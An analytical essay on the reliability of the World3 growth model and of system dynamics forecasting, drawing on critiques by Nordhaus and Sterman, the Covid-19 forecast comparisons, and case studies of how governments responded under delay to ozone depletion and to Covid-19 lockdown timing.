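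Some of the fitted values cannot describe the real world. A labour force can't be larger than the working-age population. Nebel and colleagues used carbon dioxide as their measure of pollution, and it enters the air as soon as someone burns the fuel, so a delay of 116 years (111.8 in the paper's text) is not a property of the gas. The program probably lengthened the delay because that slowed the model's pollution, which was rising too fast. The large change in the lifetime of capital may come from an error in the starting value, since two years is implausibly short for factories and 15 years is an ordinary assumption.

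Parameters can drift like this when the data do not contain enough information to fix them. Two or three numbers can describe a smooth curve that rises for fifty years, so eight such curves supply perhaps twenty, fewer than the 35 parameters. Nebel and colleagues found that different starting values and weights led to different sets of parameters with similar errors. When they started from the standard run's figure for resources, the fitted amount ended up slightly below it. When they started from twice that figure, the fitted amount ended up between the two. The data were therefore not enough to determine the amount of resources, which affects when the collapse comes.

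They stress that every version they tried overshot and collapsed. But they did not change World3's equations, and a model that combines exponential growth, a fixed stock of resources and delays will overshoot for a wide range of parameter values. Their result is therefore stronger evidence about the equations than about the world. They also write that the relationships in the model hold only for the rising part of the curves.

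### The test against 2025

Unlike earlier work, the recalibration gave dates that were close enough to check. Berndt Warm checked them in a guest blog post, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (2026). When he ran the model with the parameters from Nebel and colleagues, industrial output collapsed in 2025 or earlier. He compared this with world production of motor vehicles, which he used as a stand-in for industry as a whole. Vehicle production had peaked in 2017 but was high again in 2025, so the slump had not happened.

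Nebel and colleagues had warned against relying on the timing of the peak, so the error in timing does not refute their broader claim. Warm attributes it to the Covid-19 years, which he thinks distorted their data. He raised the initial resources from 1.3 to 1.55, the value at which the model's industrial output best matched vehicle production, and kept all their other parameters. In his run, industry is at its peak now and world population starts to fall around 2030.

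This repair illustrates the problem with fitting. Changing one adjustable number turned a failed forecast into a match with the past, and the new forecast again puts the turning point just ahead. Warm lists the year industrial output peaked in successive versions without doubled resources: 2010 in the 1972 book, about 2018 in the technical volume that followed, about 2020 in the 2004 version and 2023 in the recalibration. A sceptic can say that the predicted collapse keeps moving later, while a defender can answer that the date has moved only 13 years in half a century, so the world has been getting closer to it.

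Warm's test is also narrow because it uses a single industry, whose output depends on subsidies for electric cars and demand in China. He also treats the model's abstract resource units as tonnes of coal, oil and gas, and admits that the two may not match. When he estimated total resources from past fuel production instead, he got between 1.8 and 2.05, depending on how he treated China and recent oil discoveries. He compared three resource values with vehicle production up to 2025 and could not say which was right. He expects production in 2026 to 2028 to distinguish between them.

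## Objections to forecasting with system dynamics

World3 has had critics since it appeared, and many of their complaints apply to any system dynamics model. The economist William Nordhaus reviewed its forerunner, World2, in "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data" (1973). Forrester, Low and Mass replied in 1974, and Nordhaus wrote a second long critique in 1992.

### Relationships nobody measured

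In his 1973 review, Nordhaus wrote that Forrester had taken none of World2's variables or relationships from data or empirical studies. In an interview that Oltmans printed in *On Growth* (1974), he said that until someone checked the equations, they might as well describe an ant colony or life on Mars.

Nordhaus's main example was population. He said Forrester assumed that population grows faster as people become richer, while nearly every study had found the opposite. When Nordhaus built a simplified version of World2 with a stable or slowly shrinking population, the model produced more affluence than the world had ever known.

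Ugo Bardi, a physical chemist who defends the world models, quotes Forrester's reply to Nordhaus in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018). Nordhaus had plotted countries' birth rates against their incomes, next to a curve from one of Forrester's equations. The curve showed the effect of income with food, crowding and pollution held constant, but in real countries all of these vary together. Suppose doubling income alone adds one birth per thousand people, but richer countries are also more crowded, which removes three. Births in the data will then fall by two per thousand, even though the equation for income is correct. When Forrester, Low and Mass ran the complete model, birth rates changed with income roughly as they did in the data.

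The reply rebuts Nordhaus's test, but it doesn't show that the individual equations are right, because several wrong equations can produce a plausible combined result. Nordhaus (1992) later made a narrower complaint in *Lethal Model 2*, that the Limits to Growth team had not estimated its equations for people's behaviour statistically, though it had tried to match some of them, such as those for population, to available data. He also praised the team's documentation.

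Forrester argued that modellers should include relevant variables even when they have no data on them, because leaving a variable out amounts to giving it an effect of zero, which he called "probably the only value that is known to be wrong". Sterman (2002), in *All models are wrong*, endorses this argument but calls it "sloppy and lazy" to ignore data that do exist.

Forrester's rule works well for a variable such as staff morale, which managers can at least observe, but less well for World3's limits, such as the harm done by extreme pollution, which nobody could have measured. The modellers' guess may be better than assuming zero effect, but any forecast of collapse that depends on it is no more certain than the guess. Bardi compares Forrester with Newton, who also proposed a law before fitting it to data. But astronomers could check Newton's law against the orbits of planets, and nobody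 has yet observed a world economy reaching its limits.

### Small changes that reverse the result

In *Models of Doom* (1973), a group at the University of Sussex found that the results of both world models were very sensitive to a few key assumptions, and thought the MIT team had been too pessimistic about these. Vermeulen and De Jongh (1976) studied this sensitivity mathematically in *Parameter sensitivity of the Limits to Growth world model*. Later accounts of their work report that changing three parameters by 10 per cent in 1975 removed the collapse.

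The table shows how such small changes could matter. It uses the earlier simple example of industrial capital, with each of its three numbers made 10 per cent less or more favourable to growth.

| | Less favourable | Original | More favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital needed per unit of goods | 3.3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Share of goods reinvested | 27% | 30% | 33% |
| Lifetime of capital (years) | 13.5 | 15 | 16.5 |
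| Growth of capital per year | 0.4% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| Capital after 50 years (start = 1) | 1.2 | 4.0 | 14.9 |

An industry's capital grows by the difference between two much larger flows, new capital and worn-out capital, so modest errors in estimating each flow can almost eliminate the forecast growth or double it. Compounding then enlarges the error. An industry that grows by a fifth in fifty years reaches its limits much later than one that quadruples, if it reaches them at all.

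A modeller can answer that history rules out most of these alternatives. From 1900 to 1970, capital grows sevenfold with the original numbers but by less than a third with the unfavourable ones, so anyone who had used the unfavourable numbers from the start would have noticed the mismatch with the historical record. Changing all three numbers in 1975 avoids this check, but it assumes that the world changed its habits that year, much as the world does in the book's own policy runs.

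It is therefore fairer to treat this result as a warning about dates than as a refutation. Nebel and colleagues' refitting supports this reading, since the peaks shifted but the collapse remained.

Changes to the equations do more damage. Nordhaus (1992) wrote down a simple model of growth with fixed land and a dwindling stock of resources. Population grows by 1 per cent a year, people use 0.5 per cent of the remaining resources each year, and labour earns 60 per cent of income, capital 20, land 10 and resources 10. Output per person then grows only if technology improves by more than

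0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year.

The first term is the drag from more people sharing the same land and resources, and the second is the drag from using the resources up. Technology had historically improved by 1 to 2 per cent a year in developed countries, four to eight times the threshold. Nordhaus writes that living standards rise for ever if technology improves faster than the threshold, and that societies decay to extinction if it improves more slowly.

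That contrast exaggerates what happens in a human lifetime. In Nordhaus's model, people are 6 per cent poorer after a century if technology improves by 0.2 per cent a year, and 6 per cent richer if it improves by 0.3 per cent. His result is persuasive mainly because historical rates are far above the threshold. At 1 per cent a year, people end the century about two and a half times as rich. Nordhaus also set overshoot aside, calling it unsurprising in models with so many equations, so his model doesn't cover late reactions.

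He also argued that nonlinear models can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point lead to very different futures. His example is a population in which each generation's size depends on the income of the one before. A small population quadruples every generation, but crowding reduces the increase as the population grows. A population that starts at 30 per cent of the size at which output falls to zero is at 4 per cent of that size after ten generations, while one that starts at 30.1 per cent is at 62 per cent.

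This example doesn't show that World3 is chaotic. Equations of this kind become chaotic only if a small population multiplies about 3.6 times per generation, which means growing more than 4 per cent a year if a generation is 30 years. The world's population has never grown much faster than 2 per cent a year, and at that rate Nordhaus's equation settles down smoothly. The Limits to Growth team also reported that overshoot and collapse was by far the most frequent outcome in thousands of runs. Nordhaus's answer was that they varied numbers within a structure that made decline inevitable. Doubling the resources, for instance, doesn't have the same effect as letting technology keep improving. Sterman largely agrees with the general point, writing that results usually depend much more on what a model includes, and on how it represents decisions, than on the values of its parameters.

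### Prices, substitution and invention

Economists object mainly to what the world models leave out. In the interview with Oltmans, Nordhaus complained that when resources run short in Forrester's model, prices don't rise, firms don't economize or recycle, and nobody invents anything. He called the people in it "just dumb lemmings" and added that the model has no political system that might step in where prices fail. Hecox (1976), in *Limits to Growth Revisited*, reports a similar complaint that birth rates in World3 depended largely on economic conditions, which left no room for a vigorous family-planning programme in a poor country.

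Economists can test World3's mechanism for resource depletion. If miners and drillers use up the best deposits first, each worker should produce less over time unless technology compensates. Nordhaus collected American figures for output per hour.

| Industry | Change per year, 1965–73 | Change per year, 1973–89 |
|---|---|---|
| Iron mining | +3.7% | +4.3% |
| Copper mining | −0.3% | +6.0% |
| Coal mining | −1.0% | +3.4% |
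| Oil and gas | +4.3% | −3.5% |
| All business outside farming | +2.0% | +0.7% |

Technology more than offset depletion in all three kinds of mining after 1973, and only oil and gas behaved as the model implies. These figures cover one country and measure labour instead of capital, but they suggest that modelling a single world resource is too crude. Robert Stavins, commenting on Nordhaus's paper, added that reserves of many minerals had grown because rising prices encouraged exploration, recycling and the use of substitutes.

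Sterman replies that economists have also left something out, and quotes the energy economist Morris Adelman, who wrote that minerals "will never be depleted" because investment keeps adding to known reserves. In stock-and-flow terms, Adelman assumes that the inflow to reserves comes from an infinite source. But each barrel found leaves one fewer to find, so exploration must eventually become less productive, even with high prices. Sterman describes models in which scarcity raises prices and encourages exploration, while exploration drains the undiscovered stock. In these models, production grows and prices often fall for a long time before depletion reverses both trends.

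Sterman's example was American oil. Production in the 48 contiguous states peaked in 1970 and had fallen by more than half by 2002, despite better technology and periods of record prices. Companies then learned to extract oil from shale by horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing, and by 2018 the United States was producing more oil than in 1970. Sterman's point about the finite stock and the economists' point about invention both still hold, but including all the right feedback loops in a model was not enough to tell which would be stronger over the next twenty years.

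The two sides disagree mainly about how easily people can replace a scarce input. In Nordhaus's growth model, labour and capital can always replace resources, so a slow general improvement in technology is enough to offset scarcity. In World3, each unit of industrial output needs a certain amount of resources, so technology helps only by reducing that amount. The standard run starts with a supply that would last 250 years at constant use. If output grows by 4 per cent a year, that supply lasts 60 years if use per unit of output stays the same, 71 years if it falls by 1 per cent a year, and 125 years if it falls by 3 per cent. The supply lasts for ever only if use per unit falls by at least 4.4 per cent a year.

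Nordhaus concedes that his optimistic result depends on substitution. If some resource is essential, output must eventually shrink as fast as the resource does, unless people learn to use less and less of it. A price system, he writes, "can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it". He says the disagreement is empirical and no theory can settle it.

Prices also fail where nobody owns the stock. Stavins thought overshoot and collapse were plausible for wild species, because hunters and fishers pay nothing for the animals they remove. Some species also cannot recover once too few are left to find mates. He noted that the blue whale was still declining in 1992, 27 years after the ban on hunting it. Pollution is another example, because a factory pays for its fuel but not for releasing smoke into the atmosphere.

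Economists' models have gaps too. Sterman examined the first version of DICE, which Nordhaus built in the early 1990s to link the economy and the climate. In it, 36 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions never enter the atmosphere, and the rest eventually leaves it without accumulating anywhere else. It also assumes that businesses and consumers plan perfectly over centuries and that the economy responds to prices with little or no delay. These assumptions make waiting to cut emissions look safer than it is, and later versions corrected only the missing carbon. Cointe, who traced the argument from World2 to today's climate-economy models, finds that assumptions about technology have been controversial throughout because they largely determine which futures a model can produce.

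This objection is serious for models of overshoot in general. Prices and invention are balancing loops, so a model that leaves them out is too pessimistic, but one that treats them as instant is too optimistic because it ignores their delays.

### What counts as a valid model

World3's data from the growth phase could not show how large its resources were, and they may not show a delay either. Suppose a quantity grows by 5 per cent a year when it is small, and more slowly as it approaches a limit. Its growth rate could depend on its present size or on its size 40 years ago. When the quantity has reached a tenth of its limit, it grows by 4.5 per cent a year without the delay and by 4.9 per cent with it, a difference that ordinary errors in economic statistics could hide.

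Yet the two models give very different forecasts. Without the delay, growth slows and the quantity settles at its limit, but with the delay it overshoots. Close to the limit, the delayed model reduces to the equation for a gap that does not grow, with bτ = 0.05 × 40 = 2. Because this is above π/2, the swings never die away. A researcher who chose between the models by their fit to the past would be close to guessing whether the quantity will overshoot.

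Validation was one of the disputed points in Featherston and Doolan's 2012 review of criticisms of system dynamics. Sterman argues that no one can establish that a model is true. He wants modellers to check that units match, test extreme conditions, vary the model's structure as well as its parameter values, and use interviews and other qualitative evidence alongside statistics. He blames many failures on modellers who closely reproduced historical data but never asked whether the model suited its purpose.

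This is sensible advice, but "useful" is a looser standard than "accurate", and the people who judge usefulness are often the ones who built the model or paid for it. Sterman sees this danger and asks modellers to publish everything and invite their critics in. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, looked at how Forrester and Dennis Meadows defined a valid and useful model and concluded that they had overstated how suitable theirs was for making policy.

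In practice, the best way to tell competing model structures apart is to measure the delay or the limit directly. Sterman did this for one mechanism in the beer game, where he estimated from players' orders how much of the supply line they took into account. Fitting a model to total costs would not have shown this as clearly.

### Precise numbers, and the defence that they are not forecasts

Nordhaus told Oltmans that people would ignore a man who announced that everyone would be dead in a hundred years, but that "the computer somehow lends a dignity" to the same statement. The publicity for *The Limits to Growth* made this problem worse. According to Hecox, the publisher hired a public relations firm, and 250 guests attended the launch at the Smithsonian Institution in March 1972. The full technical report took more than two and a half years to reach the public. The World2 model had led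 to essentially the same conclusions a year earlier but attracted far less attention.

Numbers can also look precise when people disagree about what they measure. The 1992 update, *Beyond the Limits*, described a sustainable world with industrial output of $350 a person, which it said could match the material comfort of Europe in 1990. Nordhaus took industrial output to mean national income and calculated that the figure was too low by a factor of 58. Dennis Meadows told him that the $350 referred to consumer goods at 1968 prices. Nordhaus still found it too low by a factor of 11, and pointed out that the model had no such variable. Some of this gap comes from trying to match physical output to money, which a reader of the book could hardly have known.

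Defenders answer that the models were never forecasts. Sterman says the method is meant to show the patterns of behaviour that a system's feedback structure produces, so that people look beyond the latest events. In *New truths begin as heresies*, Lane (2019) states that the studies for the Club of Rome did not forecast, but he accepts that readers easily take the models' insights as forecasts, however clearly the modellers deny it.

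*The Limits to Growth* (1972) made forecasts, though loose ones. It called a sudden, uncontrollable decline "the most probable result" of continuing the trends of the time, and said that growth would certainly stop within a century. In *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?*, Bardi (2025) insists that models are not predictions, then says that they can start to look like predictions as the future gets closer.

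The defence is reasonable, but it has serious drawbacks. Without dates, a model cannot support the book's most striking comparison, in which policies work if they start in 1975 and fail if they start in 2000. A government also can't use it to decide where to set an advance trigger. The model becomes very hard to prove wrong as well, because somebody who predicts overshoot at an unspecified date can treat every year without a collapse as part of the long rise beforehand.

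Modellers who don't predict dates can still make their claims about a pattern easier to test by predicting the order of events. World3, for example, implies that the share of capital used for extraction rises well before industrial output falls. If output fell while that share stayed low, the mechanism would be wrong, whenever the fall happened.

### How accurate were the Covid-19 models?

Covid-19 provided a much better test of forecasting, because dozens of teams repeatedly predicted the number of deaths in the United States. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collected their projections. In *Enhancing Long-Term Forecasting* (2022), Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan used them to find out which kinds of model did best over different periods.

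Rahmandad and colleagues found that three features were associated with better long-range forecasts. The more accurate models represented how the disease spreads instead of extending a curve. They also projected how people would react as the epidemic changed. Before each forecast, the modellers reset the model to the latest data so that earlier random errors did not carry forward. Rahmandad's team then built a small model with all three features, which gave useful forecasts up to 20 weeks ahead and was about as accurate as the best models in the collection.

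People's reaction to deaths matters so much because it forms a balancing loop. Suppose that one infected person infects 2.5 others when nobody is worried, and that people see fewer friends as deaths rise, so that the number becomes

2.5 / (1 + d/10),

where d is the number of deaths a day in some city. The epidemic stops growing when this number is 1, which happens at 15 deaths a day. A forecaster who starts with twice the true number of infections still arrives at 15, only earlier. If the disease is slightly more contagious, and the 2.5 should be 2.7, the figure is 17.

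If people did not react to an epidemic, infections would grow exponentially, and an error of one percentage point in the daily growth rate would become a fourfold error in infections after 20 weeks. Reinforcing loops like this one enlarge forecasting errors, while balancing loops, such as people becoming more cautious when deaths rise, shrink them. But deaths come weeks after infections, and people relax when deaths fall, so the epidemic overshoots and returns in waves.

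This result supports both sides of the old argument. Nordhaus complained in 1974 that the people in Forrester's model did not adapt, and adaptation turned out to be central. But Rahmandad and colleagues represented it with the kind of feedback loop that Forrester's method was designed for, and their model did not need many equations to forecast well.

The comparison of the teams' models is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because the models differed in many ways at once. Rahmandad and colleagues also designed their own model after learning which features had worked. Conditions were unusually good for forecasting, too. Modellers could estimate how strongly people reacted because they had weekly data on deaths from many places that went through several waves of the disease. By contrast, World3 can draw on only one world's history, and its most important feedback loops have barely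 begun to act.

### Three uses of a model

How much these objections matter depends on the model's purpose. Lane separates models that give specific answers, such as the value of a pension, from models for exploring policies and models for finding out whether a mechanism matters. The table groups the five objections in a similar way.

| Objection | Dated forecast | Comparison of policies | Account of a mechanism |
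|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships are guesses | Serious | Serious if the policies work through the guessed relationship | Minor if other evidence shows that the mechanism exists |
| Small changes alter the result | Serious | Serious only if they change which policy is better | Minor unless the pattern itself changes |
| Prices and invention are missing | Serious | Serious, because it favours early action | Serious, because a missing loop may cancel the effect |
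| Other structures fit the data | Serious | Serious if the structures favour different policies | Serious until someone tests the mechanism separately |
| Numbers look too precise | Serious | Moderate | Minor if the modeller omits the numbers |

A forecast for a specific date has to overcome all five objections. It can when the forecast period is short, the data are frequent and the modeller has seen the feedback loops operate many times, as with Covid-19. A forecast of the world economy in 2060 meets none of these conditions.

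Explaining a mechanism requires much less than forecasting does. Lane describes a study by Lade and colleagues (2017) of how land and sea absorb carbon dioxide. Plants and oceans take up more of the gas when there is more of it in the air, but the warming it causes makes them store less. Lade and colleagues used a deliberately simple model to test whether these opposing effects were large enough to matter. They were, which gave a reason to measure them better but did not predict when anything would happen. The equations for delayed correction likewise give a reason to measure the delays of real institutions.

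Comparing policies is the most useful of the three for governments, and the hardest to judge. A model can rank two policies correctly despite errors that would make its forecast wrong. An earlier start is better in all versions of World3, but how much better varies, and a government needs to know the size of the benefit because acting early has drawbacks. A modeller can help by running the comparison under several model structures, including one where prices respond quickly and invention is rapid, and reporting where the ranking changes.

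Where it does change, the government must decide without a reliable model. Nordhaus thought that acting on a best guess usually comes close to the best policy, except when the stakes are very large, the outcomes are lopsided, the damage is irreversible or people learn along the way. He also warned that waiting until the uncertainties are resolved probably means waiting forever.

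## Ozone and Covid-19: governments acting under delay

Damage to the ozone layer from the 1970s and the spread of Covid-19 in 2020 both grew while governments decided what to do. The gases that harm ozone took more than a decade to double in the air, while Covid-19 infections doubled in about three days. Governments left unusually full public records of both dangers, with dates for the warnings, decisions and effects, which make it possible to measure the response delay directly.

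### How long the ozone response took

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, could destroy it. CFCs hardly break down near the ground, so they drift upwards for several years until ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. Each chlorine atom can then destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

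The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) gives the dates of the treaties, and the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the dates of the peak and the expected recovery.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their warning |
| 1977 | A United Nations conference adopts a plan of action |
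| 1981 | Treaty negotiations begin |
| 1985 | The Vienna Convention commits countries to research but not to cuts; British scientists report the Antarctic hole |
| 1987 | The Montreal Protocol sets the first binding cuts, in force from 1989 |
| 1990 and 1992 | Countries agree to end CFC production, in rich countries by 1996 |
| About 2000 | Ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica peak |
| About 2066 | Antarctic ozone returns to its 1980 level, if current policies continue |

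After the warning about ozone-depleting chemicals, governments took 13 years to decide to act. Rich countries took nine more to end production, and concentrations over Antarctica kept rising for about another four, as old equipment leaked and the gases drifted upwards. The delay from warning to peak was about 26 years. It caused an overshoot, and Antarctic ozone will have spent about 85 years below its 1980 level by the time it recovers.

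In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station each October had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this. The US National Academy of Sciences had been lowering its forecast of the eventual worldwide loss, from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. The models left out reactions that occur on the icy clouds that form over Antarctica in winter. These reactions make chlorine far more destructive.

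When delegates signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the aircraft measurements that would later tie it to chlorine were still under way. The delegates were therefore acting largely on a forecast, as an advance trigger requires, and the forecast turned out to be too optimistic.

### Why the first treaty was too weak

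The 1987 treaty required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. That cut was too small to stop these gases from building up in the air. Suppose a gas survives in the air for 100 years on average, and the air holds 20 years' worth of current emissions, which is roughly right for one of the main CFCs in the late 1980s. About a hundredth of the gas in the air breaks down each year, which equals a fifth of a year's emissions. Emissions therefore have to fall by 80 per cent just to stop the amount in the air from growing.

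If emissions fall by half, the stock keeps growing until it equals 50 years of emissions at the original rate, two and a half times its starting level. If emissions stop completely, the stock shrinks by 1 per cent a year and takes about 70 years to halve.

### Why it worked in the end

The early warning helped even though the treaty came late. After 1974 many consumers gave up CFC spray cans, and the United States and a few other countries banned most of them within several years. Production of the two main CFCs had been growing by about 10 per cent a year. At that rate, production in 1987 would have been about three and a half times its 1974 level, but reported production that year was close to the 1974 level. The stock of CFCs in the atmosphere was still growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year in the mid-1980s, but much more slowly than if production had kept rising.

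CFCs, unlike most pollutants, also came from few enough firms that governments could negotiate with them. DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1986 it said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation made them worth selling, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The treaty created a market for substitutes, which then made stricter limits cheaper to meet.

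The negotiators had also made the treaty easy to revise. Countries must ratify an amendment to add a new chemical, but adjustments to the timetable for a listed chemical take effect automatically. A scientific panel reports every four years. Governments tightened the rules in 1990, 1992, 1997 and 1999. Developing countries had extra time to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their additional costs. By November 2026 the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty.

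Some of the substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments amended the treaty to cut HFCs too.

### The recovery date

The last full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels in about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration has already posted the executive summary of the 2026 assessment on its page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, and the full report is due at the end of December.

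An exemption in the treaty may delay the ozone layer's recovery. The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found both assumptions wrong in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports their findings that use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent now escapes. By weight, emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would have been if use had stayed level and leakage had been as low as assumed. At current rates, this would delay recovery at middle latitudes by seven years (range six to eleven), to about 2073.

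That date implies a starting point of 2066, much later than the 2040 given in the 2022 assessment. The two dates probably refer to different things. Ozone at these latitudes can return to its 1980 level before the chemicals do, because carbon dioxide cools the upper atmosphere and slows the reactions that destroy ozone.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to its recovery. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026) attributes to unusually strong winds around Antarctica. It averaged 25 million square kilometres, and would have been about 3.5 million larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak. Suzanne Paulson, an atmospheric scientist interviewed in *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* (Kovac, 2026), agrees that the hole has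 not worsened but thinks it has healed more slowly than scientists predicted.

A government that set policy by the size of each year's ozone hole would have loosened its controls in 2025 and rushed to tighten them in 2026. The Montreal Protocol avoids this by controlling production, which countries can count, instead of responding to the size of the hole. However, in November 2026 the parties could not agree on new monitoring stations, which could show where hidden emissions come from.

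### What officials could see in March 2020

Researchers at Imperial College London and Oxford later estimated that 14,000 people in the UK had caught Covid-19 by 3 March 2020 and 200,000 by 14 March, which implies a doubling time of 2.9 days. The official count on 14 March was 1,140 cases and 21 deaths.

Testing was scarce, but case counts would have lagged behind infections even with plenty of tests. People develop symptoms about five days after infection, and a test result might follow five days later. Deaths usually occur about three weeks after infection. The table shows how much an epidemic grows during these delays.

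| Sign | Days after infection | Growth if infections double every 3 days | Growth if they double every 5.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 5 | 3 times | 2 times |
| Confirmed case | 10 | 10 times | 3.5 times |
| Death | 21 | 128 times | 14 times |

If one infected person in a hundred dies, a single death suggests there were about 100 infections three weeks earlier. That number has since grown to about 12,800 if infections double every three days, or about 1,400 if they double every five and a half days.

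British officials were working with the slower figure. On 16 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told the public that cases could double every five or six days. A week later the government's scientific advisers put the doubling time for patients in intensive care at three to four days. How officials arrived at the earlier figure is disputed. The bloggers julesandjames (2023) wrote to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that testimony by Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, contradicted documents from the time.

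The error made waiting seem less harmful than it was. A week's delay multiplies infections by 2.4 if they double every five and a half days, and by five if they double every three. At the faster rate, the lag between infections and deaths was far longer than the limit of 1.44 doubling times, so a government could not rely on death counts and had to act on a projection.

### What an earlier lockdown would have changed in England

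Johnson announced advisory restrictions on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, concluded that the response had been "too little, too late". According to the Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. It added that restrictions before 16 March might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

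The figure matches an Imperial College model in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. The model reproduced the actual epidemic, with 48,600 deaths by 1 July. In the model, locking down a week earlier cut deaths to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400, and locking down a week later raised them to 132,800. Measured from the central figure of 48,600, the earlier lockdown would have saved about 10,000 to 33,000 lives.

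Deaths fall by about half in this model, less than the four-fifths that a three-day doubling time would suggest. The most likely reason is that the model moves only the lockdown earlier. People had already begun to keep apart by 23 March, so infections were growing more slowly in the last week before lockdown.

*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* modelled starting both voluntary distancing and lockdown a week earlier. In the model, this cut confirmed cases by 74 per cent by 1 June, which corresponds to a doubling time of 3.6 days, and prevented about 34,000 deaths. It also shortened full lockdown from 69 days to 35, because infections rise quickly and fall slowly. Each day of delay therefore added nearly five days of lockdown on average. However, the study relies on laboratory-confirmed cases, which depended on who could get a test.

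### The United States and elsewhere

Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University made the best-known estimate of how many deaths earlier action would have prevented in the United States. They fitted a model of infections within and between counties to reported cases, deaths and data on people's movements, then reran the spring with transmission falling a week earlier in each county. In the first version of the paper, from May 2020, they estimated that this would have prevented about 36,000 deaths by 3 May, or 55 per cent of the total. Moving the measures two weeks earlier would have prevented about 83 per cent.

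Studies of other countries also found large effects from a few days' difference. The review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* cites a model in which China would have had 40,991 cases by the end of April if it had acted five days earlier, and 351,874 if it had acted five days later. In *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, a study of Germany, each infected person passed on the virus at a rate of 0.41 a day and recovered at a rate of 0.12. Cases therefore grew at a rate of 0.29 a day, doubling every 2.4 days and multiplying by about four in five days. Whether restrictions came in suddenly or gradually made little difference to cases, provided they were centred on the same day.

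All these estimates assume that people would have reacted to earlier restrictions as they did to the real ones. *Better strategies for containing COVID-19 pandemic* makes this assumption explicit for the US and the UK. It takes the curve for how many people each infected person infects, which fell after governments acted, and moves it five days earlier without changing its shape. But by 23 March people had seen the news from Italian hospitals, and some had lost relatives. A week earlier, they might have been less willing to stay at home.

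### The critics

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson argue that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. Their criticism of the presentation is fair, since the Inquiry's announcement gives the estimate of 23,000 without the wide range around it.

An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) calls the Inquiry's figure "simply not credible", citing a meta-analysis that found lockdowns cut Covid deaths by just over 3 per cent on average. The 3 per cent figure matches the work of Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke, who compared the average restrictions of spring 2020 with milder ones such as Sweden's. Both figures can be roughly right, because theirs measures the average effect of stricter rules across many countries and dates, while the Inquiry's measures the effect of a week's delay when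 infections were multiplying.

The comparison also raises a harder question for the Inquiry about how much people would have changed their behaviour without an order. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded that fatal infections in the UK were probably already falling before the lockdown of 23 March. If so, advice and fear had already done much to reduce infections, and the Imperial model overestimates the effect of the legal order. Wood's result doesn't weaken the case for acting earlier, because it suggests that the milder measures of 16 March might have been enough if introduced sooner, as the Inquiry also thought possible.

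*Estimating time-dependent contact*, a study of the Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland, also found that the effect of an earlier lockdown depended on what people were already doing. In most simulations, locking down earlier led to substantially fewer hospital admissions over the next 50 days. But bringing the second lockdown forward by a week made no clear difference in either jurisdiction, because people had already started to reduce their contacts.

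The death tolls also count deaths only up to 3 May, 1 June or 1 July. People who escape infection in spring can still catch the virus in autumn, and the Imperial researchers note that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought its autumn measures forward. The estimates therefore show deaths avoided in the first wave, some of which might only have been postponed.

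### Tightening and loosening

England had three national lockdowns, beginning in March 2020, November 2020 and January 2021. Between lockdowns, the government reopened shops, pubs and restaurants, then closed them again. Reacting late to deaths can be enough to produce this cycle.

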